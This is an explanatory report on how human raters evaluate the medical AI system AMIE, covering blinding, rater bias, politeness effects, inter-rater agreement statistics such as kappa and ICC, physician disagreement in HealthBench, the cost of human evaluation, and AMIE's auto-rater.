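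If a doctor types "ok any fever?" and an editing program changes it to "Thank you for telling me that. Have you had a fever?", raters would credit the doctor with courtesy the doctor didn't show. If the program instead cuts AMIE's message down to "any fever?", it removes what the empathy axis is meant to measure. Editing could also make the patient's replies seem strange, such as three anxious sentences written in reply to a curt question that now reads as kind.

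Rewriting a transcript also doesn't reduce bias in the actors' ratings, because the actors have already read the original messages. A program could rewrite each message before the actor reads it, so that both interviewers seem to write alike, but the actor would then be rating the program's edits as well as the interviewer.

Raters can judge which medical history is more complete without reading the dialogue, whose wording might reveal which interviewer was the AI. An editor could extract the medical facts each interviewer obtained and present them as two summaries in the same format. To judge tone and clarity, raters need the original words. For these judgments, researchers can only make recognition less likely, for example by limiting reply length and having each rater read few transcripts, and then measure how often raters recognize the AI anyway.

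### How the clinic study tested its blind

Brodeur and colleagues took much more care over blinding when comparing AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the doctors in the Boston clinic. AMIE tended to list more diagnoses, so they cut both lists to the length of the shorter one. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to arrange every management plan under the same three headings: diagnostic steps, treatment and follow-up. The researchers checked 270 of the outputs by hand to make sure the meaning had not changed.

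The researchers also asked the clinicians to guess which output came from AMIE. According to the preprint, the clinicians guessed correctly in 59% of cases (95% confidence interval: 49% to 69%). Since that interval includes 50%, they seem to have done barely better than chance.

The 59% figure is misleading because it counts cases in which the clinicians made no guess as wrong guesses. They guessed in about 82 of the 98 cases (84%) and were right in 58, or about 71% of the guesses they made. Guessing by coin toss in 82 cases would give 41 correct answers on average, and would give 58 or more less than once in a thousand attempts.

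Blinding therefore partly failed, though less than the 71% figure may suggest. Three clinicians rated each case. If the reported guess was their majority view, each clinician would need to be right only about 64% of the time, which is better than chance but far from certain, for the majority to be right 71% of the time.

The content of the plans probably helped some raters guess whether a doctor or AMIE wrote them. A doctor who had felt the patient's abdomen or read an old scan could propose a narrower and more practical plan, and reformatting couldn't hide that without changing the plan. A correct guess therefore doesn't prove that style revealed the source. For example, a clinician who expects an AI to order too many tests may guess correctly because AMIE did order more. To separate the effects of style and content, researchers can ask raters what prompted each guess. They can also compare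 the scores from raters who guessed correctly, guessed wrongly, or didn't guess. If AMIE scores about the same in all three groups, recognizing the source had little effect on the ratings.

Cutting the lists removed the advantage AMIE gained from length, which seems fair, but it meant the clinicians were no longer comparing what each side had produced. If the doctor named only two conditions, for example, the clinicians never saw a correct diagnosis that AMIE had ranked third.

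Even with these flaws, testing whether the blind worked is clearly better than assuming it did. The test takes one extra question, and without it no one could discuss how badly this blind failed.

### What an "AI" label does to ratings

If raters recognize the AI, their scores could rise or fall. Experiments that attach different labels to the same text suggest that ordinary people rate it lower when it is labeled as coming from an AI.

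*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,280 people. Participants read the same replies to patients' questions, but the researchers told some that a physician had written the replies, others that an AI had, and others that a physician had worked with an AI. Participants who believed an AI was involved, even alongside a physician, found the replies less reliable and less empathetic, but no harder to understand.

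Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) separated the effect of a reply's label from the effect of its writing in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*. People described a difficult situation in their lives and received a reply from a person or an AI, with a label that sometimes misstated which one wrote it. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, but people felt less heard when they thought a reply came from an AI.

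Imperfect blinding therefore did not necessarily help AMIE in the 2025 study. Actors who recognized it may have rated it lower, in which case its lead would have been larger if the blinding had been perfect. The specialists' bias is harder to predict, because a physician may resent a machine that does a colleague's job or may be impressed by it. Experiments on members of the public don't show which reaction physicians would have.

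Patients in the Boston clinic rated AMIE lower than actors had in earlier studies. The patients knew they were talking to an AI, while the actors had not been told. Some of the difference may come from the AI label rather than from the patients being ill or less practiced at describing symptoms.

Knowing that they are talking to an AI can change what patients say. Nagda and colleagues cite an experiment by Moritz Reis and colleagues in which people who believed they were talking to an AI chatbot gave poorer reports of their symptoms than people who believed they were talking to a physician. Actors working from a script will mostly supply the same facts either way. But when a real patient tells an AI less, the case becomes harder to diagnose, which affects the AI's diagnosis as well as its ratings.

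Researchers can measure how labeling a response as an AI's or a doctor's affects ratings by randomly varying the label. This is acceptable with volunteers reading invented cases, but it is wrong to mislead sick patients about whether a doctor is listening. Whether to blind raters also depends on the study's purpose. Blinded ratings are better for testing whether AMIE's words are kinder than a doctor's. A clinic that wants to know how its patients will respond to AMIE needs ratings from people who know it is an AI, because its patients will know too.

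### Specialists judging generalists

A rater's training affects what they consider good work. Another referee in the *Peer Review File* objected that the 2025 study introduced "significant bias" by having specialists judge primary care. Specialists mostly see patients referred by other doctors, so serious disease is much more common among the people they treat. The referee also argued that generalists tend to communicate in a more patient-centered way and have more practice rating learners on it.

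Suppose a woman has had mild stomach pain for four days. A generalist might suggest waiting a week, since most such pain goes away. A gastroenterologist, who mostly sees patients whose pain persisted, may find that advice careless and prefer a long list of possible diseases and an early scan. AMIE listed more possible diseases than the PCPs did. If the specialist raters thought like this gastroenterologist, some of AMIE's higher scores for diagnosis and management could reflect a preference for acting over waiting that would be a fault in primary care. The referee wondered whether AMIE had learned the same preference.

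The crossover design does not correct for this bias, because all the raters on both sides share the specialist's outlook. Adding a fourth or fifth specialist would only make the average rating more stable, and it would still reflect the same preference.

For the video study, Nagda and colleagues replaced the specialists with 20 primary care physicians (PCPs), whom they considered more suitable peers. These raters still favored AMIE, giving it 83% of the checklist points, compared with 68% for the PCPs being rated. Specialist raters therefore seem unlikely to fully explain AMIE's earlier lead. The studies are only loosely comparable, however, because the scenarios, system and medium also changed.

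The new panel's members had more experience than the doctors they judged, averaging 15 years of practice since residency compared with 4.5. Experienced physicians might expect a lot from junior colleagues or make allowances for them. Researchers could directly measure how much a rater's background matters by having specialists and generalists score the same set of existing transcripts.

### Raters with a stake in the result

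In the Boston preprint, Brodeur and colleagues give the initials of the eight clinicians who rated AMIE, and all eight match names on the paper's author list. The raters appear to be hospital doctors, not Google employees, and the researchers made sure that no clinician rated a conversation they had supervised. Even so, people who have spent months on a study usually want it to succeed, and may judge an awkward exchange more charitably than an outsider would.

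An even smaller group judged diagnostic accuracy. The initials of the three internists who settled each patient's final diagnosis match those of the paper's two first-named authors and one of its senior authors. Two of the three then read AMIE's lists and transcripts and separately scored how closely each list matched the final diagnosis, before resolving their differences. Neither was blind at that stage. A rater who hoped AMIE would do well could be lenient in judging, for example, whether "muscle strain" is close enough to "rib injury".

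There is some evidence against a strong bias toward AMIE. In the comparison of management plans, the same eight clinicians scored the doctors significantly higher for practicality and cost. Raters who strongly favored AMIE and could recognize it more often than not would probably have scored it higher. This evidence applies less to the conversation ratings, because every transcript was AMIE's and the scores were close to perfect.

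Studies usually use outside raters to reduce personal interest in the result. The video study used a panel separate from the doctors who held the consultations. However, a company that selects and pays the raters still has some influence over who they are. The easiest safeguard is to publish the transcripts so that anyone can rescore them. This is possible with staged consultations, but real patients' medical conversations are private, and patients can sometimes be recognized even after their names are removed.

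### Politeness

People often soften criticism when they have just met someone it might hurt. The Boston patients filled in their questionnaire just after talking to the physician who had supervised their chat with AMIE. A patient who found AMIE tiresome might have hesitated to rate it poorly after a friendly doctor from the project had helped them.

Politeness may have influenced the patients' ratings. Fewer than one patient in ten gave an unfavorable rating on any item of the GMCPQ, and some of the many neutral answers about honesty and confidentiality may have come from patients who had a low opinion but did not want to say so. The ratings can't show how often this happened.

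People can be polite even to a computer. In *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999), Nass, Moon and Carney had people work with a computer and then evaluate it. Those who evaluated it on the same computer were more favorable than those who did so on a different computer or on paper. The Boston patients used a separate online form, which was better. A system that asks patients to rate it at the end of a consultation would probably get higher scores.

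Being watched probably also changed how patients behaved, which no change to the questionnaire would fix. Brodeur and colleagues think that patients who knew a physician was observing were probably less inclined to challenge AMIE, for instance by confronting it with something they had read online. Such challenges can lead a language model to change its advice, so the patients may have rated an easier conversation than they would have had alone at home.

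Having patients complete the questionnaire between the end of the chat and the doctor's return would reduce politeness bias and stop the doctor's explanations from improving AMIE's scores. A delay of a few minutes would be safe for most people, and the supervisor could skip the questionnaire whenever the chat had raised an urgent concern. But the skipped cases would be some of the worst conversations, so the researchers would have to report them separately to avoid inflating the average score.

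## Agreement between raters

Low agreement between raters shows that a score depends partly on who gave it, though close agreement doesn't make the score valid. Researchers usually report agreement as a single coefficient, where 1 means the raters always agreed. The coefficient depends heavily on how much the cases differ and on the formula used. Different formulas can produce a value near 0.9 or below zero from the same ratings.

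### Raw agreement and chance

Raw agreement, P, is the share of rater pairs that gave the same answer, averaged over all cases. Three raters form three pairs. If all three answer "yes" to a question about a case, every pair agrees and the case scores 1. If two answer "yes" and one answers "no", only one of the three pairs agrees and the case scores 1/3.

Raters can reach a high P without paying attention. Two raters who ignore the transcripts and answer "yes" 95% of the time will agree in about 90% of cases (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905). Kappa statistics correct for this:

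κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. A negative value means the raters agreed less often than chance would predict (University of York teaching page, *Measurement in Health and Disease*).

Versions of kappa differ in how they define chance agreement, Pₑ. Fleiss' kappa estimates it from the answers the raters gave. If a share p of all their answers were "yes", then Pₑ = p² + (1 − p)². Randolph's kappa assumes that a guessing rater would choose every option equally often, so with two options Pₑ is always 1/2 and the formula reduces to κ = 2P − 1.

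### The same ratings, two very different kappas

Suppose three raters judge 100 cases. All three answer "yes" in 92 cases, and two of the three answer "yes" in the other 8. Raw agreement is 0.92 × 1 + 0.08 × 1/3 = 0.947, so Randolph's kappa is 2 × 0.947 − 1 = 0.89.

For Fleiss' kappa, 292 of the 300 answers were "yes", so p is 0.973 and Pₑ is 0.973² + 0.027² = 0.948. The raters' agreement of 0.947 is slightly below that, and kappa comes out at about −0.03. A second invented panel has the same raw agreement but a more even mix of answers:

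| | Nearly all "yes" | Evenly mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous "yes" | 92 | 46 |
| Unanimous "no" | 0 | 46 |
| Split two to one | 8, all for "yes" | 8, four each way |
| Raw agreement | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.03 | 0.89 |

Statisticians call the result in the middle column the kappa paradox. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters*, it arises when observed agreement and expected chance agreement are both high. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives a similar two-rater example in which kappa is also negative.

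The raters nearly always agreed, but the value is negative because whenever one answered "no", the other two answered "yes". The ratings therefore contain no evidence that the raters could identify the cases that deserved a "no". In the evenly mixed panel, the raters clearly could tell the two kinds of case apart. Randolph's kappa is the same for both panels because it depends only on raw agreement.

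*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* describes another option, Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to most answers falling in one category. AC1 is 0.94 for the first panel. According to the article, the usual verbal labels for kappa values, such as "substantial", do not apply to AC1.

Reporting agreement separately for each answer is more informative than any of these coefficients. In the first panel, another randomly chosen rater agrees with a rater's "yes" 97% of the time and with a rater's "no" 0% of the time.

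### What AMIE's agreement figures measure

In the 2025 study, Tu and colleagues measured agreement among the three specialists who rated each scenario. They converted each specialist's five-point scores for AMIE and the PCP into a yes/no outcome, whether the specialist had rated AMIE at least as well as the PCP, and calculated Randolph's kappa from these outcomes. Because different specialists covered different scenarios, the researchers calculated kappa separately for each location and specialty and then averaged the results.

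Tu and colleagues describe agreement between raters as "substantial" (above 0.6) or "almost perfect" (above 0.8) on 31 of the 32 axes. The values ranged from 0.51 for eliciting medication history to 0.91 for explaining information comprehensively.

They chose Randolph's kappa because "no" answers were rare on several axes. The specialists often rated AMIE as equal to the PCP or better, much as in the first invented panel. Krippendorff's alpha, the alternative they rejected, also estimates chance from the raters' answers, and it would give −0.02 for that panel. Their choice was reasonable, because a reader who saw −0.02 might wrongly conclude that the specialists had answered at random. But it is easy to read too much agreement into the value that Randolph's kappa gives.

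Suppose three specialists score empathy in the same pair of consultations:

| | AMIE | PCP | AMIE at least as good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Specialist B | 5 | 2 | Yes |
| Specialist C | 2 | 1 | Yes |

This counts as perfect agreement, even though the specialists disagree about whether AMIE was better than the primary care physician, by how much, and whether it was good.

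High values of Randolph's kappa on the yes/no outcome show that the specialists seldom disagreed about whether the PCP had done better, so AMIE's results didn't depend on a few enthusiasts outvoting their colleagues. They don't show that specialists would give a consultation similar scores, or that they could identify the scenarios in which AMIE did worse. Kappa can be high even when raters' answers don't depend on the case. If raters answer "yes" at random with probability p, it will average (2p − 1)², which at p = 0.95 is 0.81, or "almost perfect" agreement.

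With three raters and a yes/no outcome, Randolph's kappa (κ) can be converted into the share of unanimous cases, which is (1 + 3κ)/4, provided that all three gave a score. For medication history, the specialists were therefore unanimous in about 63% of scenarios.

The chest-pain consultations with Patricia Wilson suggest one reason for the splits. Neither AMIE nor the PCP asked her directly what medication she took, but she volunteered to both that she had no prescriptions. She also mentioned a vitamin preparation to the PCP, who asked which vitamin it was. One specialist might credit both interviewers with a medication history because the transcripts contain the information, while another might favor the PCP for the follow-up question. The axis may also have a low kappa because AMIE's lead there was less one-sided.

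### Agreement in the 2026 disease management study

Liévin and colleagues used the same method for their three-visit study, and their values were higher. Kappa ranged from 0.67 to 1.00 across 46 axes and exceeded 0.8 on 41 of them, compared with 21 of 32 in 2025. The table shows some axes that both studies used, with the share of unanimous cases that each kappa implies:

| Axis | 2025 study | 2026 study |
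|---|---|---|
| Eliciting medication history | 0.51 (63%) | 0.85 (89%) |
| Appropriate escalation | 0.64 (73%) | 0.96 (97%) |
| Appropriate management plan | 0.69 (77%) | 0.92 (94%) |
| Eliciting systems review | 0.88 (91%) | 0.79 (84%) |
| Showing empathy | 0.89 (92%) | 0.95 (96%) |

The higher kappa may mean that the specialists applied the axes more consistently, but kappa would also rise if AMIE improved and fewer specialists ever preferred the PCP. The published values aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

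Agreement was 1.00 on four axes, including whether the interviewer avoided making things up. Fleiss' kappa would be undefined (zero divided by zero) if every specialist answered "yes" in every case. The lowest value, 0.67, was for how well the plans followed clinical guidelines overall, which is hard to judge because a plan may follow one recommendation and depart from another.

Reporting three outcomes (AMIE better, equal, PCP better) would show much of the disagreement that the yes/no outcome hides. Measuring whether specialists agree on the scores themselves requires a statistic that uses the whole scale.

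### The intraclass correlation and ceiling effects

A rater who gives a 4 and a rater who gives a 5 disagree less than raters who give a 1 and a 5. The kappas above count both as simple disagreement. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) takes the size of the gap into account by comparing the variation between cases with the variation between raters:

ICC = V(cases) / [V(cases) + V(raters) + V(residual)]

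Each V is a variance, a measure of how widely values spread. V(cases) covers real differences between the cases, V(raters) covers differences in the raters' leniency, and V(residual) covers the rest, such as one rater's dislike of one reply. For the average score of k raters, researchers divide V(raters) and V(residual) by k. Some versions of the ICC leave out V(raters), so a rater who always gives one point less than everyone else doesn't lower the ICC. Those versions measure consistency, while the formula above measures absolute agreement.

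The ICC can be low even when raters differ very little. Suppose V(raters) and V(residual) total 0.15. If the cases range from very poor to excellent and V(cases) is 0.60, the ICC is 0.60/0.75 = 0.80. If nearly all the cases are good and V(cases) is only 0.10, the ICC falls to 0.10/0.25 = 0.40, even though the raters are equally precise. A ceiling effect, in which most scores are close to the top of the scale, lowers the ICC in this way.

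Zhao, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had three experienced clinicians score answers to questions about health after childbirth. In one part of the study, ChatGPT 5.5 and DeepSeek V3 each answered 30 guideline-based questions three times. The clinicians had practiced together on sample answers and did not know which model had written each answer, but the ICC for their average score was 0.44 for correctness and 0.41 for safety, both poor on the scale the researchers used.

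Almost all the scores were high and close together. The median correctness score was 4 out of 5 for each of ChatGPT's 90 answers, and DeepSeek's medians averaged 3.88. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the clinicians had trouble making fine distinctions between good answers. The correctness scores clustered below the maximum of 5, but a lack of variation lowers the ICC wherever on the scale the scores cluster.

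The clinicians agreed much better on answers to real questions from 120 women who had recently given birth, where the ICC rose to 0.90 for both correctness and safety. ChatGPT averaged 4.75 for correctness and DeepSeek 3.35.

However, that figure pools the two models' answers, so it partly reflects how far apart the models were. In a third task, writing nursing care plans, each of ChatGPT's plans had a median safety score of 5. The ICC for safety was still 0.84, because DeepSeek's plans averaged 3.61. Clinicians could reach a high ICC mainly by agreeing that ChatGPT's plans were safer, without agreeing on which of DeepSeek's plans were least safe. Calculating the ICC separately for each model would show whether they agreed on that.

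A low ICC means that the score for any single answer is a poor guide to its quality. A difference between two systems can still be real, since random disagreement tends to average out over many answers. Zhao and colleagues treat their comparisons on the qualities on which raters agreed poorly as exploratory, which seems sensible, especially as the 90 answers per model came from only 30 questions.

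In the Boston clinic study, every conversation's median score for addressing concerns was the maximum, so the ICC for that axis would probably be near zero no matter how carefully the clinicians had read the transcripts.

### Doctors who agree with themselves but not each other

In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025) had physicians compare GPT-4o with two medical models from the researchers' own company, John Snow Labs. For each task, such as summarizing a patient's notes, a physician preferred one of two answers, called them equal or rejected both, and did so separately for factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness.

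Three physicians rated the same sample so that the researchers could measure agreement. For factuality, in the comparison between GPT-4o and the smaller medical model, the ICC ranged from −0.35 to 0.33 depending on the version of the statistic. Even the highest value, which was for the average of all three physicians and ignored differences in leniency, had a confidence interval that included zero. Agreement was highest on conciseness and lowest on factuality, which is a concern for a medical evaluation.

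Kocaman and colleagues conclude that the physicians were consistent in their relative judgments even though their exact ratings differed. That seems too generous, given that the consistency of a single physician's ratings was only 0.14. They also describe ICC2 as a measure of consistency, but it normally measures absolute agreement. The ICC may be a poor fit for these ratings because "reject both" has no natural place on a scale from preferring one model to preferring the other.

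The most useful part of the study is a repeat test, in which the physicians rated the same material again two weeks later without seeing their earlier answers. About 83% of their choices were unchanged. The ICCs between each physician's two rounds were 0.93, 0.65 and 0.60, far higher than the agreement between physicians on factuality. This comparison is rough because the repeat test covered all three qualities, not just factuality. Still, it suggests that much of the disagreement came from physicians' different but fairly stable views, and less of it from carelessness.

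### Physicians' disagreement in HealthBench

Much larger sets of physicians' judgments now exist, though they cover written responses to health questions rather than whole diagnostic interviews. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is the best studied. Physicians read a conversation and a model's response, then decided whether the response met a particular criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. Two physicians judged most cases, and physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

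The choice of kappa matters here too. Physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases. If every case is treated as having two raters, Fleiss' kappa is about 0.36 and Randolph's kappa is 0.55.

Physicians' strictness or leniency explained little of their disagreement. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in decisions, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual graders, the disagreement rate barely changed.

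They attribute the remaining 81.8% to physicians reacting differently to particular cases and to inconsistency within each physician. This overstates the disagreement because their statistical model has no term for the individual case, so the remainder also includes real differences between good and bad responses, which raters are supposed to detect. The 22.5% disagreement rate implies that disagreement within cases makes up roughly 60% of the total variation, which is still a large share.

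Their most practical finding concerns uncertainty. A separate group of physicians had labeled some conversations as missing information or ambiguously worded, and others as uncertain only because medicine has no clear answer:

| Type of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases in which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

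Missing information more than doubled the odds that raters disagreed, while medical uncertainty alone made no detectable difference. But the labels for these two factors explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better-written cases would reduce disagreement without eliminating it.

Disagreement was highest, at 30%, on whether a response sought the context it needed, and 26% on emergency referrals. Both are central to a diagnostic interview. A panel may agree much less on whether the system should have asked another question than on whether its answer was clear.

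Other benchmarks show similar levels of agreement. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, reports a Cohen's kappa (a version for two raters) of 0.51 between two physicians over 911 items. It also reports an average F1 score of 0.76. The HealthBench researchers used this measure because one answer is much more common than the other. For each answer, F1 is twice the number of cases in which both physicians gave it, divided by the total number of times the two gave it. The average gives "met" and "not met" equal weight. If two physicians each said "not met" in four cases out of 100, but never in the same case, they would agree 92% of the time but have an average F1 of only 0.48.

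*ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 matched decisions about Chinese medical cases. Agreement varied with the model they were judging. About 6% of cases had an F1 below 0.6 for the three models with the highest agreement, compared with over 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Because agreement depends on the responses as well as the raters, researchers who test a new version of AMIE should measure it again rather than rely on the 2025 values.

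### What more raters buy

If raters' errors are independent, averaging their scores makes the result more reliable. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the improvement. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of k similar raters is:

R = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

For r = 0.4, three raters give 1.2/1.8 = 0.67 and six give 2.4/3.0 = 0.80:

| Number of raters | Reliability of their average |
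|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.87 |

Each extra rater adds less reliability than the one before. The typical decision-support study in the review behind QUEST used two raters, which would give a reliability of only 0.57 here. In the postpartum study's guideline questions, a single clinician's reliability for safety was 0.19. The formula gives 0.41 for three clinicians, as Zhao and colleagues reported, and 18 would be needed to reach 0.80. When reliability is that low, including some worse answers or defining the axis more clearly will probably help more than recruiting 15 more obstetric experts.

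The formula assumes that the new raters are as good as the old ones and that their errors are unrelated, so it doesn't account for a bias they all share.

### Raters or cases?

More raters make the score for one consultation more reliable, but a doctor's performance also varies from one consultation to the next. A PCP may take an excellent history of chest pain and a poor one of dizziness. Researchers in medical education call this case specificity, and it's the main reason an OSCE has many stations.

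Borgohain and Mariathas cite Geoffrey Norman and colleagues, who analyzed the scores of 6,342 medical students and found that about 80% of the error arose at the level of individual test items. An item is narrower than a whole consultation, so the figure is only a rough guide to error in an OSCE.

Case specificity means that a station is hard for one candidate and easy for another. The PACES marks discussed earlier are consistent with this, even though stations accounted for only 1% of the systematic variation, because that figure measures only how much the stations differed in average difficulty.

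An invented example shows what this means for a study's design. Suppose that 80% of the error in a single rating comes from the choice of case and 20% from the rater, with a total error variance of 1. A research team can afford 30 ratings of a doctor:

| Design | Calculation | Error variance of the doctor's average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cases, 3 raters each | (0.8 + 0.2/3) / 10 | 0.087 |
| 30 cases, 1 rater each | (0.8 + 0.2) / 30 | 0.033 |

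Spreading the ratings over more cases cuts the error by more than half. But the team would have to stage 20 more consultations and could no longer measure agreement. A compromise is to have one rater score most cases and three score a random sample.

The 2025 averages for AMIE cover 159 scenarios, so they don't depend much on any one case. Results for individual doctors would be far less secure, because the 20 primary care physicians held only about eight consultations each.

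### What the median hides

Tu et al. and Zhao et al. both took the median of three raters' scores. Like a majority vote, the median protects against one careless rater but discards dissent. Scores of 5, 5 and 1 have the same median as scores of 5, 5 and 5. In the panel with 92 unanimous cases, the majority vote is "yes" in all 100, so the result omits the eight objections.

A median can hide disagreement between raters, which matters most for safety, where the lone dissenter may be the only one who noticed a problem. If two specialists give a consultation about chest pain the top score of 5, and the third gives it a 1 because the interviewer never mentioned going to hospital, the median of 5 would place it among the best consultations in the study.

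The median is also less reliable than the average when errors are roughly bell-shaped. If a single rater's reliability is 0.4, the median of three raters' scores has a reliability of about 0.60, compared with 0.67 for the average. The ICC that Zhao and colleagues report for three clinicians applies to the average, so it probably overstates the reliability of the median scores they compared.

Researchers can keep the median and report how often raters split, along with the lowest score each consultation received. They can also bring in an extra judge. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians judged each response independently. To check one physician against the other two, the researchers used the pair's shared judgment as the reference, and a fourth physician decided where the pair disagreed. This ensures that disputed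 points are looked at again, but a reader who sees only the final answer can't tell that the experts disagreed.

### When disagreement is a mistake

Having specialists rate some transcripts twice shows how often they make mistakes that they would correct on a second reading. For example, the PCP in Patricia Wilson's case told her to go to the emergency room only if her pain returned. A specialist who reads quickly might see the words "emergency room" and give full marks for urgency, but would probably change the score after reading the message again. Such mistakes may be common even among experts. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

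Raters sometimes disagree because the transcript is missing information. AMIE never asked Patricia whether resting had eased her pain. One specialist might assume it had and consider angina the obvious diagnosis, while another might not. Tu and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the specialists an answer key. Raters of conversations with real patients have no such key, but they could say what else they needed to know.

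Two specialists can also read everything correctly and still disagree, because they differ on how to weigh missing a rare disease against ordering an unnecessary test. If one gives a 5 to a plan to wait a week and the other gives it a 1, the average of 3 matches neither opinion. More training could make them agree, but only by teaching one to apply the other's preference.

Medical uncertainty did not increase disagreement in HealthBench, but the physicians there were judging whether a response met a written criterion. They could agree that a reply should admit uncertainty without agreeing on what the patient should do. Rating an axis such as "appropriate management plan" requires the specialist's own clinical judgment, so uncertainty may well affect agreement more. In the 2025 AMIE study, kappa was 0.69 for the management plan and 0.64 for escalation, compared with 0.83 or higher on all five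 axes for explaining information. This pattern is consistent with an effect of uncertainty, though a smaller lead for AMIE on the management plan and escalation axes could also produce it.

Researchers can separate mistakes from differences of opinion by having raters score independently, discuss the cases where they disagree, and then score those cases again. If a specialist says "I missed that" and changes the score, the disagreement came from a mistake. If both specialists understand each other's reasons and keep their scores, the researchers should report the disagreement. They also need to keep the original scores, because a junior doctor may give way to a senior one without being persuaded.

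## The cost of human evaluation and its automatic substitutes

Extra raters, repeat ratings and discussions of disputed cases all take up clinicians' time, which is already scarce in these studies. Researchers have therefore begun to replace specialists with auto-raters and patient actors with AI-simulated patients. With both, a team can test thousands of conversations in a few days.

### Counting the hours

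The 2025 AMIE study had 159 scenarios and two consultations for each. Three specialists scored each of the 318 consultations on 32 axes, which makes 954 assessments and about 30,500 ratings. The actors gave as many as 8,300 more ratings.

Tu and colleagues told the actors to finish each consultation within 20 minutes, so the actors spent at most about 106 hours chatting and the primary care physicians (PCPs) at most about 53. If a specialist needed 15 minutes to read and score each consultation, the assessments took about 240 hours. Judging the conversations probably took longer than holding them, not counting the time to write scenarios and train actors.

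Johri, Jeong and colleagues, in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, estimated the cost of a much larger test. Their method, CRAFT-MD (Conversational Reasoning Assessment Framework for Testing in Medicine), uses one language model to play the patient and another to mark the diagnosis. For 10,000 conversations, they compared it with using people throughout:

| | People | CRAFT-MD |
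|---|---|---|
| Playing the patient | About 500 hours, at 3 minutes per conversation | Part of a computer run of 48 to 72 hours |
| Judging the conversation | About 650 hours of expert time, at 4 minutes each | Part of the same run, plus 15 to 16 hours of expert time |

Expert time falls by about 98%, mainly because the experts read far fewer conversations. Two dermatologists checked 180 conversations, and both read the same third of them, for a total of 240 readings. At four minutes each, these would take 16 hours. A team could save as much expert time by keeping human judges and giving them only a sample, though it would learn less about the unread conversations.

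Three minutes is also short for a medical interview. If each conversation took the full 20 minutes allowed in the AMIE study, people would spend more than 3,300 hours playing the patients.

### Small samples and late results

Human evaluation is expensive, so studies are small and miss rare harms. If AMIE gave dangerous advice in one conversation in 1,000, a study with 159 AMIE conversations would have only a 15% chance of including such a case. A 95% chance would require about 3,000 conversations and, with three specialists assessing each one, about 9,000 assessments.

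Human studies are also slow. In the Boston clinic study, Brodeur and colleagues took from April to November 2025 to complete 100 conversations, and they could not settle each final diagnosis until eight weeks after the appointment.

After 50 conversations, AMIE had become slow because the research servers were short of computing power, so the researchers replaced its base model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, expecting only a slight drop in performance. The switch was reasonable because patients would otherwise have waited longer for each reply, but the published averages therefore combine results from two systems. Comparing the two halves of the study would reliably detect only a large difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%, the researchers would have needed about 200 patients for each model.

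An updated model can be worse at some tasks than the version it replaces. Johri and colleagues tested two versions of the open model Mistral without giving them a list of possible answers. The newer version was about 5 percentage points more accurate when it read a written summary of the case, but 1.5 points less accurate when it had to interview the patient. Automatic tests are well suited to catching such changes because a team can repeat them for every new version.

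### How AMIE scored conversations

Tu and colleagues built a two-step auto-rater from AMIE and used it for the four PACES axes that both actors and specialists had scored.

In the first step, AMIE receives a conversation, the description of one axis and a human rater's score. It lists what was good and bad about the conversation on that axis and then explains the score. In one published example, the human score for maintaining the patient's welfare was 4 out of 5. AMIE explained that the doctor had acted quickly and given clear instructions but offered little emotional support.

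In the second step, AMIE receives five of these conversations, one for each point on the scale, with their scores and explanations, followed by a new conversation. It writes the same kind of analysis of the new conversation and then scores it. The examples show what a 2 or a 4 looks like, which a written description of the scale may not make clear. However, AMIE generated the explanations, and the human raters may have had different reasons for their scores.

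To test the auto-rater, Tu and colleagues measured its rank-order agreement with the specialists. For each of the 159 scenarios, they used the median of the three specialists' scores to determine whether AMIE had done better than the PCP, equally well or worse. Rank-order agreement is the share of scenarios in which the auto-rater gave the same result.

The auto-rater agreed with the median about as often as an individual specialist did. It also did better than AMIE with no examples, or with examples that had no explanations. The first comparison gave the specialists an advantage, because each specialist's own score helped determine the median.

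But rank-order agreement can be high when one side usually wins. Suppose the specialists preferred AMIE in 60% of scenarios, the PCP in 10%, and neither in 30%. An auto-rater that always chose AMIE would agree with them 60% of the time. Tu and colleagues compared their auto-rater with random guessing, including guessing in proportion to how common each verdict was. In this example, proportional guessing would be right only 46% of the time, so it is an easier standard to beat.

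The measure also doesn't account for the size of the gap between the two scores. If the specialists scored AMIE 5 and the PCP 4, an auto-rater that scored AMIE 5 and the PCP 1 would still count as agreeing with them.

The researchers then used the auto-rater to check part of AMIE's training. In this part, AMIE generated both sides of a doctor-patient conversation, critiqued the doctor's side and generated a revised version. Across 1,142 conversations, the auto-rater, which was also AMIE, gave the revised versions higher average scores than the originals on all four axes.

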